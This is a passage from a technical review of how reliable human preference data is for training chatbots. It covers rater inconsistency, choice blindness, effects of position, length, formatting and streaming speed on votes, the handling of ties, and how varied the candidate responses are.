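| Minimum similarity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Matched pairs of scores | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs differing by 15 points or more | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |

In PRISM, the researchers then kept only the inconsistent pairs with the same prompt, response and model. These 44 pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, 35 on average. The researchers sorted them by judging, among other things, what kind of content the rater saw, whether the response was clearly good or bad, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it.

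| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A faulty response that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with the user that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

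The role-model answer could seem either balanced or evasive, so the researchers attributed the 33-point difference in its scores to which impression the rater had each time. They attributed the faulty response's inconsistent scores to careless reading, because it plainly failed and deserved a low score both times.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the researchers instead examined the effect of wording. They judged three of the matched pairs equivalent in meaning. One pair is about dangerously manipulating a nuclear reactor. The first request asks how to override the boron control systems while ignoring alarms, and the second asks how to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. One rater scored them 100 and 0. Across the three pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

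### How comparable the matched items are

The 35.7% figure for PluriHarms comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. By the researchers' own analysis, the prompts in four of these pairs differ in meaning and deserve different scores. In one pair, for example, the first prompt is about how a school records and shares grades, and the second is about what personal details the school holds about its pupils. Under the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases are ones where a rater noticed a real difference between two such prompts and scored them more than 15 points apart in the expected direction.

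The way Li and colleagues built the dataset makes this likely. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand seed prompts, ranging from completely harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of each seed. Two similar prompts in PluriHarms may therefore be versions of the same seed, written to differ in harm.

Even the three "equivalent" pairs are open to dispute. In one pair, a security researcher wants to find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while a student of penetration testing asks for detailed steps. Ghafouri and colleagues elsewhere treat a stated protective purpose as a reason to rate a request less harmful, and by that rule these two requests are not equivalent. The reactor requests are closer in meaning, but a plan to "maximize reactor power output" might strike someone without technical knowledge as ordinary engineering. Raters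 gave it an average of 64.7, against 79.6 for the other wording. This 15-point difference suggests that wording influenced the group, and it is better evidence than the one rater who went from 100 to 0. But without identical repeats, we can't tell how much the scores would have moved with no change in wording.

The 19.9% figure for PRISM covers more than identical texts. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompt or the response was not exactly the same. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, the same paper reports 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (54.9%), but it does not explain why the totals changed. PRISM's raters saw up to four different answers to each opening prompt. If the larger total counts pairs matched on prompts alone, many of its "inconsistencies" are raters preferring one answer to another, as the task required.

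The 44 identical cases are the strongest evidence, but some may not be judgments repeated on separate occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM displays two responses from the same model together, and these could easily be identical for a simple message such as a thank-you. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50. If the slider starts in the middle, a rater who scored only one copy would produce this pattern. The 44 cases also can't be converted into a rate, because the researchers do not report how many identical texts received similar scores.

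The researchers acknowledge that the classification is their own, and another team might sort the cases differently. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, largely because their rules count a case as a non-attitude when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference. But a rater could have a reason to dislike a greeting, for instance if the chatbot had already greeted her twice. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content, yet the researchers argue that the problem is most serious there.

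The researchers also ran a 15-person survey with new wordings. Two participants (about 13%) shifted by 15 points or more on at least one of two equivalent pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the reported average shift of 17.7 points across the two pairs, so the survey adds little evidence either way.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

A separate analysis of PluriHarms asks whether inconsistency changes the overall verdict on what is harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater $a$ and theme $t$:

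$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t}=\frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of equally many of } a\text{'s scores drawn at random}}$$

Raters with a ratio below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between ratio and average score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is "directionally biased" towards leniency. They report that removing the more inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

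This ratio measures how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on the same theme, not whether she would repeat an answer. In a dataset that runs from harmless to harmful, her scores ought to vary. For example, a strict rater might score five self-harm prompts, ordered from least to most severe, at 95, 95, 100, 100 and 100, a variance of 6. A rater who distinguishes between them might give 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, a variance of 800. If random sets of each rater's scores have a variance of 1,000, their ratios are 0.006 and 0.8. The strict rater appears almost perfectly consistent and the discriminating one close to random, even if each would repeat her scores exactly tomorrow.

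Dividing by each rater's own baseline corrects for people who use a narrow part of the scale throughout, but not for people who score everything within certain themes near the top. Strictness may therefore produce low ratios, and the correlation may not be evidence of unstable preferences. If so, by removing raters with high ratios, the developer would remove the more lenient ones and change whose values the data represents, while believing that she had cleaned it.

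Another problem with the 18.6% figure is that it may add two separate results. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

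Some of the flips would probably occur with any smaller group of raters. Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64% to fall in the middle three of the 11 harm levels, and when raters are almost evenly split, removing some of them can change the verdict. The appendix includes no comparison with a random half of the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

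### Raters who miss a swapped choice

Another way to test how firmly people hold a preference is to tell them they chose the other option. In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues had people pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

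Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the procedure to chatbot responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for an explanation. Four times per person, the page showed the response the participant had rejected. The page had no label and no second response for comparison.

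Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four swaps they were shown. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page then displayed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

People could miss a swap even if their original choice reflected a real preference. They may have had a good reason for choosing a response but forgotten the text by the next page, especially when both responses had similar content. They may have trusted the website more than their memory, or noticed the swap and said nothing. Two language models coded the explanations and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said the response was the wrong one, so a complaint about its quality did not count.

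The explanations themselves suggest that many people remembered something.

| What the explanation described | Swapped trials |
|---|---|
| The response the participant had originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| The response on the screen | 42 (21.0%) |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 (35.5%) |
| The swap itself | 18 (9.0%) |

In over a third of the trials, people gave reasons that fitted their real choice while looking at the wrong text. They clearly adopted the substitute text in only about a fifth of trials. Language models did most of this coding too, though Wu describes manual checks.

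Wu argues that people who sense a swap but don't object corrupt the data in the same way as those who miss it. In ordinary data collection, however, nobody swaps the choices and the software records the first click, so the 91% figure doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong. The result casts more doubt on quality checks that ask raters to confirm or justify their recorded choices, since people may sincerely defend a choice they never made. Wu would have had to show the same pairs again to learn whether the choices were stable, which the paper leaves for future work.

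Wu cites earlier research that gives more direct evidence that preferences can form during questioning. When people did not notice that the face they had chosen had been swapped for another, they tended to favour the new face when they saw the pair again. Reversing people's answers to political questions also shifted their voting intentions. These findings give some reason for caution about the 92% who endorsed their own statements in PRISM-X, since people may be more likely to agree with a statement when told it is theirs.

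### Treating a wavering choice as a weak preference

Defenders of preference data can reply that changeable answers are what their models expect. In a *random-utility model*, the value a person places on each response has a fixed part $u$ and a part $\varepsilon$ that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever response has the higher total:

$$P(A\succ B)=P(u_A+\varepsilon_A>u_B+\varepsilon_B)$$

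With a standard assumption about how $\varepsilon$ varies, this becomes the Bradley–Terry model. If a rater picks A over B 75% of the time, A's score is higher than B's by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. This is a weak preference that a reward model can learn from. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences.

Data from repeated comparisons fits this reply but does not establish it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If a rater picks A with probability $p$ each time, her two answers agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Leaving ties aside, this equals 68% when $p$ is 0.8, so everyone might have a moderate preference of 80 to 20. But the figure also fits a version of Converse's model in which raters have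 a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%, because $0.36+0.64\times0.5=0.68$.

Asking a third time would not separate these explanations, since both predict that all three answers agree 52% of the time. With four answers, the predictions for full agreement are 41% and 44%, and it would take a great many repeats to detect that difference. Raters were less consistent on choices they had marked as only "slightly better". The random-utility model predicts this, but people with no view might also tend to click "slightly better".

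Instability also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later saw the same pairs in reverse order. They repeated their exact score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. Both samples are small, but people may find it easier to be consistent about an observable property of two texts than about which one they would rather receive.

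Raters with no view are more likely to choose whatever is easiest to choose than to pick at random. If they did pick at random, it would matter little which explanation is right, because their answers, like careless clicks, would not reverse a preference. Suppose that raters have fixed preferences on 36% of occasions, split evenly between A and B, and no view on the rest. If A is longer and they pick it 60% of the time when they have no view, A's overall share is $0.18+0.64\times0.6$, or 56.4%. The reward model then learns to prefer A, even though the raters' fixed preferences are evenly split.

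The random-utility reply also has a problem when the occasions in the data differ from those in which people will use the chatbot. Suppose a rater prefers the neutral answer about Kanye West to a more opinionated one 90% of the time when she is thinking about fairness, but 30% when she is thinking about usefulness. If the query makes her think about fairness on three occasions out of four, she chooses the neutral answer 75% of the time. If it does so on one occasion out of four, she chooses it 45% of the time, and the score gap changes from +1.1 to −0.2 even though her values are the same.

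A 75 to 25 split is therefore usable if it averages over the considerations that the developer wants to count, each weighted by roughly how often it will arise in use. It is misleading if the variation comes from a technical term, the position of a response on the screen, or another feature that the chatbot should not learn to exploit.

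## How responses are displayed and which answers are allowed

Position is the easiest of these features to study, because the designer assigns it and it has nothing to do with the quality of a response. In an experiment that Wu describes, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They justified their choices by citing differences that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position.

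### Position on the screen

One extra term puts a position effect into the Bradley–Terry model. With $\delta$ for the advantage of coming first, the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(s_A-s_B+\delta p\big)$$

where $p$ is $+1$ if A comes first and $-1$ if B does. Suppose raters would choose A 55% of the time if position had no effect, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.2, and suppose $\delta=0.3$. Then A wins $\sigma(0.5)$, or about 62%, when it comes first and $\sigma(-0.1)$, or about 48%, when it comes second. A developer who always showed A second would conclude that people prefer B, however many labels she bought.

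*Counterbalancing* means showing each order equally often. Here it gives A an average of 54.9%, almost exactly the true share. The average falls slightly short because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, and the shortfall grows with the position effect. If coming first were worth 3 instead of 0.3, A would win 96% of the time when shown first and 6% when shown second, an average of 50.9%. Counterbalancing would still identify the favourite, but it would make the preference look much weaker than it is. A developer who recorded the order can avoid this problem by estimating $\delta$ together with the scores.

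People who read two responses side by side seem to show little or no position effect. The largest test comes from compar:IA, a public website that the French government runs to collect preference data in French. Visitors type any prompt, see answers from two anonymous models next to each other, and can vote for one before learning which models wrote them (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes that picked a winner, and the response labelled A won 49.94% of them. The margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, whereas a $\delta$ of 0.3 would give the favoured side about 57% of the votes between evenly matched responses. Visitors who see no difference can declare a tie, which may be why position matters less here than it did with the stockings, where people had no other basis for choosing.

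In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, human raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) suggest that raters may favour what they read last, but also that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Randomising the order of the responses would have ruled out the second explanation.

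Showing responses one after the other does create an order effect. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), which counterbalanced the order, people scored the second response about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, whether they read or heard the responses. All of these effects are small compared with those in AI judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the judges picked the same position after the order was swapped, and so reversed their verdict, in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model.

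### Length, formatting and opening words

Counterbalancing works for position because a designer can move a response without changing it. If A is longer than B, though, it is longer in both orders. With $\ell$ for length and $\gamma$ for its effect, the quantity inside the logistic function becomes

$$s_A-s_B+\gamma(\ell_A-\ell_B)+\delta p$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the last term only. The length term does not change, and a reward model will learn it as part of A's quality. To separate length from quality, a researcher has to rewrite responses so that length varies while the content stays the same, or estimate $\gamma$ from many pairs that differ in length.

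Zilinskas and colleagues estimated statistically how each style feature changed a response's odds of winning. They gave each of 116 models its own score and added terms for the differences in style between the two responses. The figures below are for a difference of one standard deviation in a feature.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
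| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

If two responses would otherwise be equally likely to win, an 11% increase in the odds means the one with more bold text wins 52.6% of the time. The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers tend to have more headers, lists and bold text, so the estimate for a feature tested alone includes some of the effect of the others. This overlap makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one feature. In the final column, the list effect nearly disappears, and the largest effect is that of vocabulary variety, which has little to do with length in this data.

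The measured effect of length depends heavily on what the analyst holds fixed. Using votes from the same website, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, estimate that doubling the length of an answer raises its chance of winning by about ten percentage points. They controlled for which two models were competing but not for formatting or vocabulary, so their figure includes the effects of other features that longer answers tend to have. They also measured length on a logarithmic scale, while Zilinskas and colleagues used raw token counts. Both estimates are positive, as are those from newer votes elsewhere. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports length coefficients of 0.17 and 0.39 from two rounds of voting, although the 0.17 is not clearly different from zero. The comparable figure that LMArena published in 2024 was 0.25.

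Length can only influence choices if the responses differ in length. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found no discernible difference in average length between the responses people preferred and those they rejected. One small model wrote all the responses, with a limit of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words.

A response also keeps its opening words when its position on the screen changes. Lambert lists strong openings among the features raters favour, but the size of the effect is not well established. An experimenter could measure it by randomly assigning different first sentences to the same answer. Comparing existing responses is less informative, because models that open with more confidence may also write better answers.

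### Bias or real preference

A preference for one side of the screen is always an error, since position doesn't make an answer more useful. Length and formatting can, because a longer answer may be more complete and bold text can help readers find the part they need. If people would still choose the longer answer after using both, a developer who removes the effect of length is discarding something they want. But if they chose it because it looked thorough at a glance, leaving that effect in trains the chatbot to pad its answers.

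The votes look the same in both cases, but Zilinskas and colleagues offer two clues. Bold text had a much smaller effect in conversations that had gone on for several turns, while the effect of vocabulary variety hardly changed. Formatting may matter less to people who have read more, although the people who continue a conversation may also differ from those who stop. Removing the style effects moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but did not bring the ranking demonstrably closer to independent tests of capability. This is only weak evidence against treating style as pure distortion, since people can reasonably value things that capability tests do not measure.

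A more direct test would be to shorten a response without losing any information, ask raters to choose between the two versions at first sight, and then have them choose again after using each version to complete a task. If raters prefer the longer version only before the task, that preference was a bias, but if they still prefer it afterward, that is a reason not to adjust the data.

### How fast a response appears

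Delivery speed, like position, can vary while the text stays the same. The operators of compar:IA accidentally created an experiment on delivery speed. From March 2026, to save money, the website answered some repeated prompts with a stored response from the same model, with the choice between stored and fresh responses made at random. Fresh responses appeared word by word as the model wrote them, taking a median of 4.3 seconds. The developers meant stored responses to look similar, but a bug shortened the pauses, so they appeared in full in a median of 0.3 seconds.

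When voters compared a stored response with a fresh one, they chose the stored one in only 22% of 474 decisive votes. Chen and colleagues could rule out differences in the writing because 265 texts had received votes in both forms. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. The Bradley–Terry difference is roughly 1.2, four times the position advantage in the earlier example. Voters explained their choices by the content. They were 23 percentage points less likely to call the instant version complete and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect, though the words were identical.

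The designers of compar:IA had expected people to trust fast answers more. People may instead give credit for work they can see, or they may take in a text better when it appears at a readable pace, and the votes are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Some of the effect comes from contrast with the other answer. The share of instant responses that received a thumbs-up fell by 3.0 points when the other response was still appearing, and by 1.4 points when both were instant.

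Voters did not favor answers that were written more slowly. In 80,205 votes between streamed answers, the 95% interval for the effect of doubling the time ran from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. A delay before the first word may work differently. In a laboratory experiment, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants rated answers as less thoughtful after a wait of two seconds than after nine or twenty. But Chen and colleagues found that doubling the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 points, from a base of about 23%. A vote between two slow answers cannot show this effect.

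The size of the instant-response penalty may not carry over to other settings. Ten prompts account for 62% of the responses in the draw, and many of those prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is. A vendor who shows raters two finished texts gives neither one an advantage. The risk arises when raters watch live output from models of different speeds, and a developer can remove it by holding back both responses and showing them at the same pace.

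### Reading and listening

Developers often train voice assistants on preferences that people expressed about written text. Broukhim and colleagues took 100 conversations from the PRISM dataset, converted the two candidate responses in each to speech, and randomly assigned people to read or listen. About nine people in each group scored each response from 1 to 100.

Readers and listeners gave the higher average score to the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance. Some of this disagreement is noise, because each average came from only nine people. But the averages had a reliability of 0.74 for readers and 0.81 for listeners, so the groups would have agreed on nearly 80% of prompts if they had been measuring the same thing. That estimate is somewhat too high, because the reliability partly reflects some prompts getting better answers than others, which doesn't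 help pick the better response within a pair. However, a separate test also found that listening changed preferences by different amounts on different prompts, with no consistent shift across all of them.

Both readers and listeners gave longer responses higher scores, but the advantage was about 40% larger for readers (p = 0.045). Listeners cannot skim or see at a glance how much text there is. This suggests that some of the preference for length in written data comes from seeing the text, though the difference is only just significant. In their comments, readers wrote more about detail and listeners more about helping the user. When listeners chose a winner, the two scores differed by 28 points on average, compared with 42 for readers. A developer who uses a cut-off chosen for text to decide which score gaps count as preferences would therefore record many of listeners' real preferences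 as ties.

### Ties and forced choices

A rater's answer also depends on which answers the designer allows. Wang and colleagues left out the option of a tie so that raters couldn't avoid choosing and would look for small differences. Their raters had also scored each response separately. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so the comparison picked up differences that the scores had missed. In the rest of these cases, raters had to choose but showed no consistent preference.

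How ties are handled can change what a chatbot learns. Suppose 90% of raters see no difference between two responses, 7% prefer A and 3% prefer B. The last column uses the end-point formula from earlier, with $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model that assigns both responses equal probability.

| Answer format and treatment | A's share | Score gap | Trained model's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties allowed, then discarded | 70% | 0.85 | about 4,800 to 1 for A |
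| Ties allowed, each counted as half a win | 52% | 0.08 | 2.2 to 1 for A |
| Forced choice, undecided raters pick at random | 52% | 0.08 | 2.2 to 1 for A |
| Forced choice, 60% of undecided raters pick B because it is longer | 43% | −0.28 | 17 to 1 for B |

Discarding ties can make a difference that nine in ten people could not see look like an almost universal preference. Forcing a choice avoids this, but undecided raters may then choose based on an irrelevant feature, as can happen with non-attitudes. Ties are common enough for this to matter. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants marked 31% of pairs as equal. A simple remedy is to allow ties and keep them in the analysis.

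A single "tie" button still combines several judgments, because a rater may press it when both responses are good, when both are useless, or when they lack the knowledge to judge. Wang and colleagues separated some of these by offering the answer "neither response is valid" and letting raters skip tasks. A "can't tell" option would separate out the pairs whose facts a rater cannot check, so the developer could send those to an expert. But a tired rater can also use it to avoid reading. Wang and colleagues did not collect a matching set of labels with ties allowed, so their data cannot show whether forcing a choice made raters read more closely.

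Averaging labels can produce ties even when each rater was forced to choose. Wang's team averaged the most similar labels for each pair, and the result was zero, a tie, for 22% of pairs, on which raters had disagreed. They dropped these pairs, along with the 10% of tasks where even the three most similar labels were far apart. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, then rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of that rise follows automatically from removing the disagreements, so 0.88 describes agreement only on the pairs that remained.

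### Strength of preference

The raters in HelpSteer2-Preference also marked how much better the chosen response was: slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). Wang and colleagues tested two ways of keeping this number, $m$, in training instead of reducing the answer to A or B. With $\Delta$ for the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the losses are

$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

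The margin loss pushes the model to widen the score gap when one response is much better. The scaled loss in effect includes the same pair three times. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that test whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses, ordinary Bradley–Terry training and the margin loss both scored 91.5%, while the scaled loss scored 92.7%. Preference strength seems to contain some usable information, but the gain was only about one point on one benchmark.

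Using strength also means deciding whose preference counts more. Suppose 60 raters find A slightly better and 40 find B much better. If a developer applies the scaled loss to each label, A receives a weight of 60 and B a weight of 120, and the model learns that B wins two times in three. This weighting may be fair to a minority with strong preferences, but it assumes that all raters mean the same thing by "much better" and that it is worth exactly three times as much as "slightly better".

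### Separate ratings or direct comparisons

A rater can instead score each response on its own. Ratings can show that both responses are bad, which a comparison cannot, but they depend on how generously each person scores. Bansal and colleagues tested whether the two formats lead to the same preferences. They had people rate single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same responses in pairs, with "equal" allowed. They then checked whether the higher-rated response had also won the comparison.

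The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of 500 pairs. Most of these disagreements were pairs rated equal in one format but not the other. Only about 14% of pairs had opposite winners in the two formats.

Some of that disagreement would occur even without a change of format, since people disagree with each other. The researchers compared one person's choice with the majority choice of three others, all in the comparison format. They counted a match as 1 and gave half credit if only one side had answered "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring ratings against comparisons the same way gives 63.1%. Changing the format therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the person, so the study is weak evidence that ratings and comparisons measure different things.

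They also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. People then judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses directly, those selected by the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time, and those selected by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%. When people rated responses instead, the two models did about equally well. The researchers conclude that each evaluation method favours the model trained on the same type of feedback, but with 553 prompts, only the direct comparisons show a noticeable difference.

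The later NVIDIA data allows a better test because the same raters scored both responses and then compared them. The difference between the two helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength and direction of the preference. Some of this agreement comes from the procedure, since people try to be consistent within one task and averaging several raters' answers removes noise. Reward models trained on the two formats also performed similarly. On RewardBench, the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0%, and the best trained only on comparisons scored 92.7%. Training on ratings first and then comparisons gave 93.7%, and a further adjustment raised this to 94.1%. Collecting both seems worthwhile, because raters who have already read the responses need little extra time to give the second answer.

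### Choosing the best of three

Anonymous pairwise choices show how many people prefer A to B and how many prefer B to C, but not whether these are the same people. A developer therefore cannot learn which preferences go together, however many choices they collect.

Two populations can split 50 to 50 on every pair of responses but differ when choosing among all three. For example, suppose two responses are cautious and nearly identical, and the third is blunt. In one population, half of the people prefer either cautious response to the blunt one, half prefer the blunt one, and nobody cares which cautious response they get. In the other population, each person's liking for each response is independent of their liking for the others.

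| | Any pair | Blunt response best of three | Each cautious response best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences go together | 50–50 | 50% | 25% |
| Independent preferences | 50–50 | 33% | 33% |

This is a version of a puzzle about red and blue buses that the economist Gerard Debreu published in 1960. The Bradley–Terry model, extended to three options, always predicts the second row. It assumes that adding an option never changes the ratio between the other options' shares, so it treats two near-copies as unrelated options.

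Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove the general result. They assume that the values people place on a set of responses follow a normal distribution with unknown averages and correlations. For three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of these would produce exactly the same pairwise choices. Best-of-three choices determine them uniquely, apart from an arbitrary zero point and unit. The key is that the two kinds of choice together reveal full rankings:

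$$P(A\succ B\succ C)=P(B\succ C)-P(B\text{ is best of the three})$$

Everyone who prefers B to C ranks either B first or A above B, so subtracting the share who rank B first from the share who prefer B to C leaves the share who rank A first, B second and C third. In the example, B is the blunt response and A and C are the cautious ones. The formula gives $0.50-0.50=0$ in the first population, because nobody ranks the blunt response between the two cautious ones. In the second population, it gives $0.50-0.33$, or about 17%.

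Knowing the correlations helps when a system serves people with different tastes. The researchers used a survey of sushi preferences to choose a two-item menu. A model without correlations picked two kinds of tuna, which appeal to the same people. A model that had learned the correlations from best-of-three choices picked tuna and sea urchin, and more of the test group found one of their favourites on that menu.

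The improvement in predicting individual choices was smaller. In simulations with strong correlations, the model trained on best-of-three choices used a person's ranking of four items to predict her next choice correctly 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the same model trained on pairs. With real data on sushi, films and jokes, the best-of-three model usually did only about as well as a model that ignored correlations. Models that tried to learn correlations from pairs often did worse than models that ignored them.

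None of these tests used chatbot responses. Thousands of people can rate the same film, but most chatbot responses appear in only one or two comparisons, so a developer would have to estimate correlations between kinds of response, such as cautious and blunt ones. The number of choices needed grows with the square of the number of items. Raters also have to read a third response for each query, and full counterbalancing requires six display orders instead of two. A developer who records which rater made each choice can instead use several pairwise choices from one person to learn which preferences go together.

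### What response times add

The time a rater takes to answer may indicate how strongly she feels. Psychologists often describe quick decisions with the *drift-diffusion model*. Evidence starts at zero and moves randomly up and down, with an average drift $v$ towards the better-liked option. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches $+b$ and B when it reaches $-b$. The boundary $b$ represents caution, because a higher boundary requires more evidence. The model predicts both the choice and the average time:

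$$P(A)=\sigma(2bv),\qquad \text{average time}=\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

The first formula is Bradley–Terry again. The second implies that people decide faster when their preference is stronger.

Suppose $b=1$, 70% of raters mildly prefer A ($v=0.5$), and 30% strongly prefer B ($v=-2$). A then wins 52% of the choices, although the average preference, $0.7\times0.5-0.3\times2=-0.25$, favours B. The choices alone cannot show this, but response times can help, because the raters who prefer B take 0.48 units of time on average and those who prefer A take 0.92.

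In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use this to estimate the average preference. They code each choice as $+1$ for A or $-1$ for B, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time $t$, and average the results. For very fast answers the weight is close to $b/t-1/b$, so a quick choice counts for much more than a slow one. They also estimate $b$ from the response times, mainly the fastest. They prove that the estimate approaches the true average as the data grows, even if each rater is anonymous and answers only once.

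In simulations, the new method's error kept shrinking with more data, while the standard method's error levelled off at a fixed bias. Another test used 13,793 decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. Both methods came close to the average of the participants' individual preferences, with a cosine similarity of about 0.998 for the new method and about 0.994 for the standard one, so there was little left to improve.

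Choosing between two sums of money takes seconds and little reading. With chatbot responses, much of the time goes into reading, so a rater with a strong opinion about two long answers could look undecided. The method also assumes that all raters are equally cautious. If they are not, it gives extra weight to the hasty ones, and a paid rater who clicks without reading would appear to have very strong preferences. Practice is another complication, since the readers in the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues became considerably faster during the session while their scores stayed stable.

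The standard preference datasets for language models do not record how long annotators take to answer, so nobody can yet use them to check how serious these problems are. Recording the times takes almost no effort, but a useful record would need to separate reading time from deciding time. This is easier with speech, because the software can record when the second response ends.

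## Which responses are offered for comparison

Raters can choose only from the responses on the screen, even when their preferences are firm, the question is clear and the display is fair. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about how healing takes time. If every candidate is secular, the developer learns only which secular reply a religious rater dislikes least.

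### Preferences that the data cannot contain

Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, such as how religious or how long it is. With $f_k(a)$ for the amount of feature $k$ in response $a$, and $w_k$ for how much raters value it, the Bradley–Terry model depends only on

$$s(x,a)-s(x,b)=\sum_k w_k\,\big(f_k(a)-f_k(b)\big)$$

If the two responses in every pair are equally religious, the weight on religion is always multiplied by a difference of zero, so any weight fits the data equally well.

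Under the end-point formula, two responses with equal scores keep the odds that the starting model gave them, so the trained chatbot does not become neutral. A model that began by giving secular replies 96% of the time will go on doing so, and raters will have had no chance to object.

Religious content, like length and formatting, has to vary separately from a response's other qualities. If every religious response is vague and every secular one is practical, people's choices show only the combined effect of religious content and practicality.

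Candidate responses that barely differ also produce unreliable labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five open datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the chosen response received the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The researchers suggest that some choices were arbitrary or between near-identical texts. The code dataset had fewer such cases, perhaps because errors in code are easier to see. The reward model also makes mistakes, so the remaining 20% to 30% is not a count of wrong labels.

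### Why candidates resemble one another

Developers usually sample candidates independently from one or more models, at a *temperature* that sets how random each word choice is. Earlier preference training may already have narrowed the range of answers those models give. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) illustrates this with an imagined survey in which 55% of people say the best way to reduce income inequality is to raise the minimum wage, and the rest choose three other policies. A model that gives the majority answer 99% of the time rarely gives the answers chosen by the other 45%. If a developer uses that model to write the next round of candidates, raters will rarely get to choose any of the other three policies.

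Using many models may add little variety, because different models can write similar things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured the cosine similarity of their meanings. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

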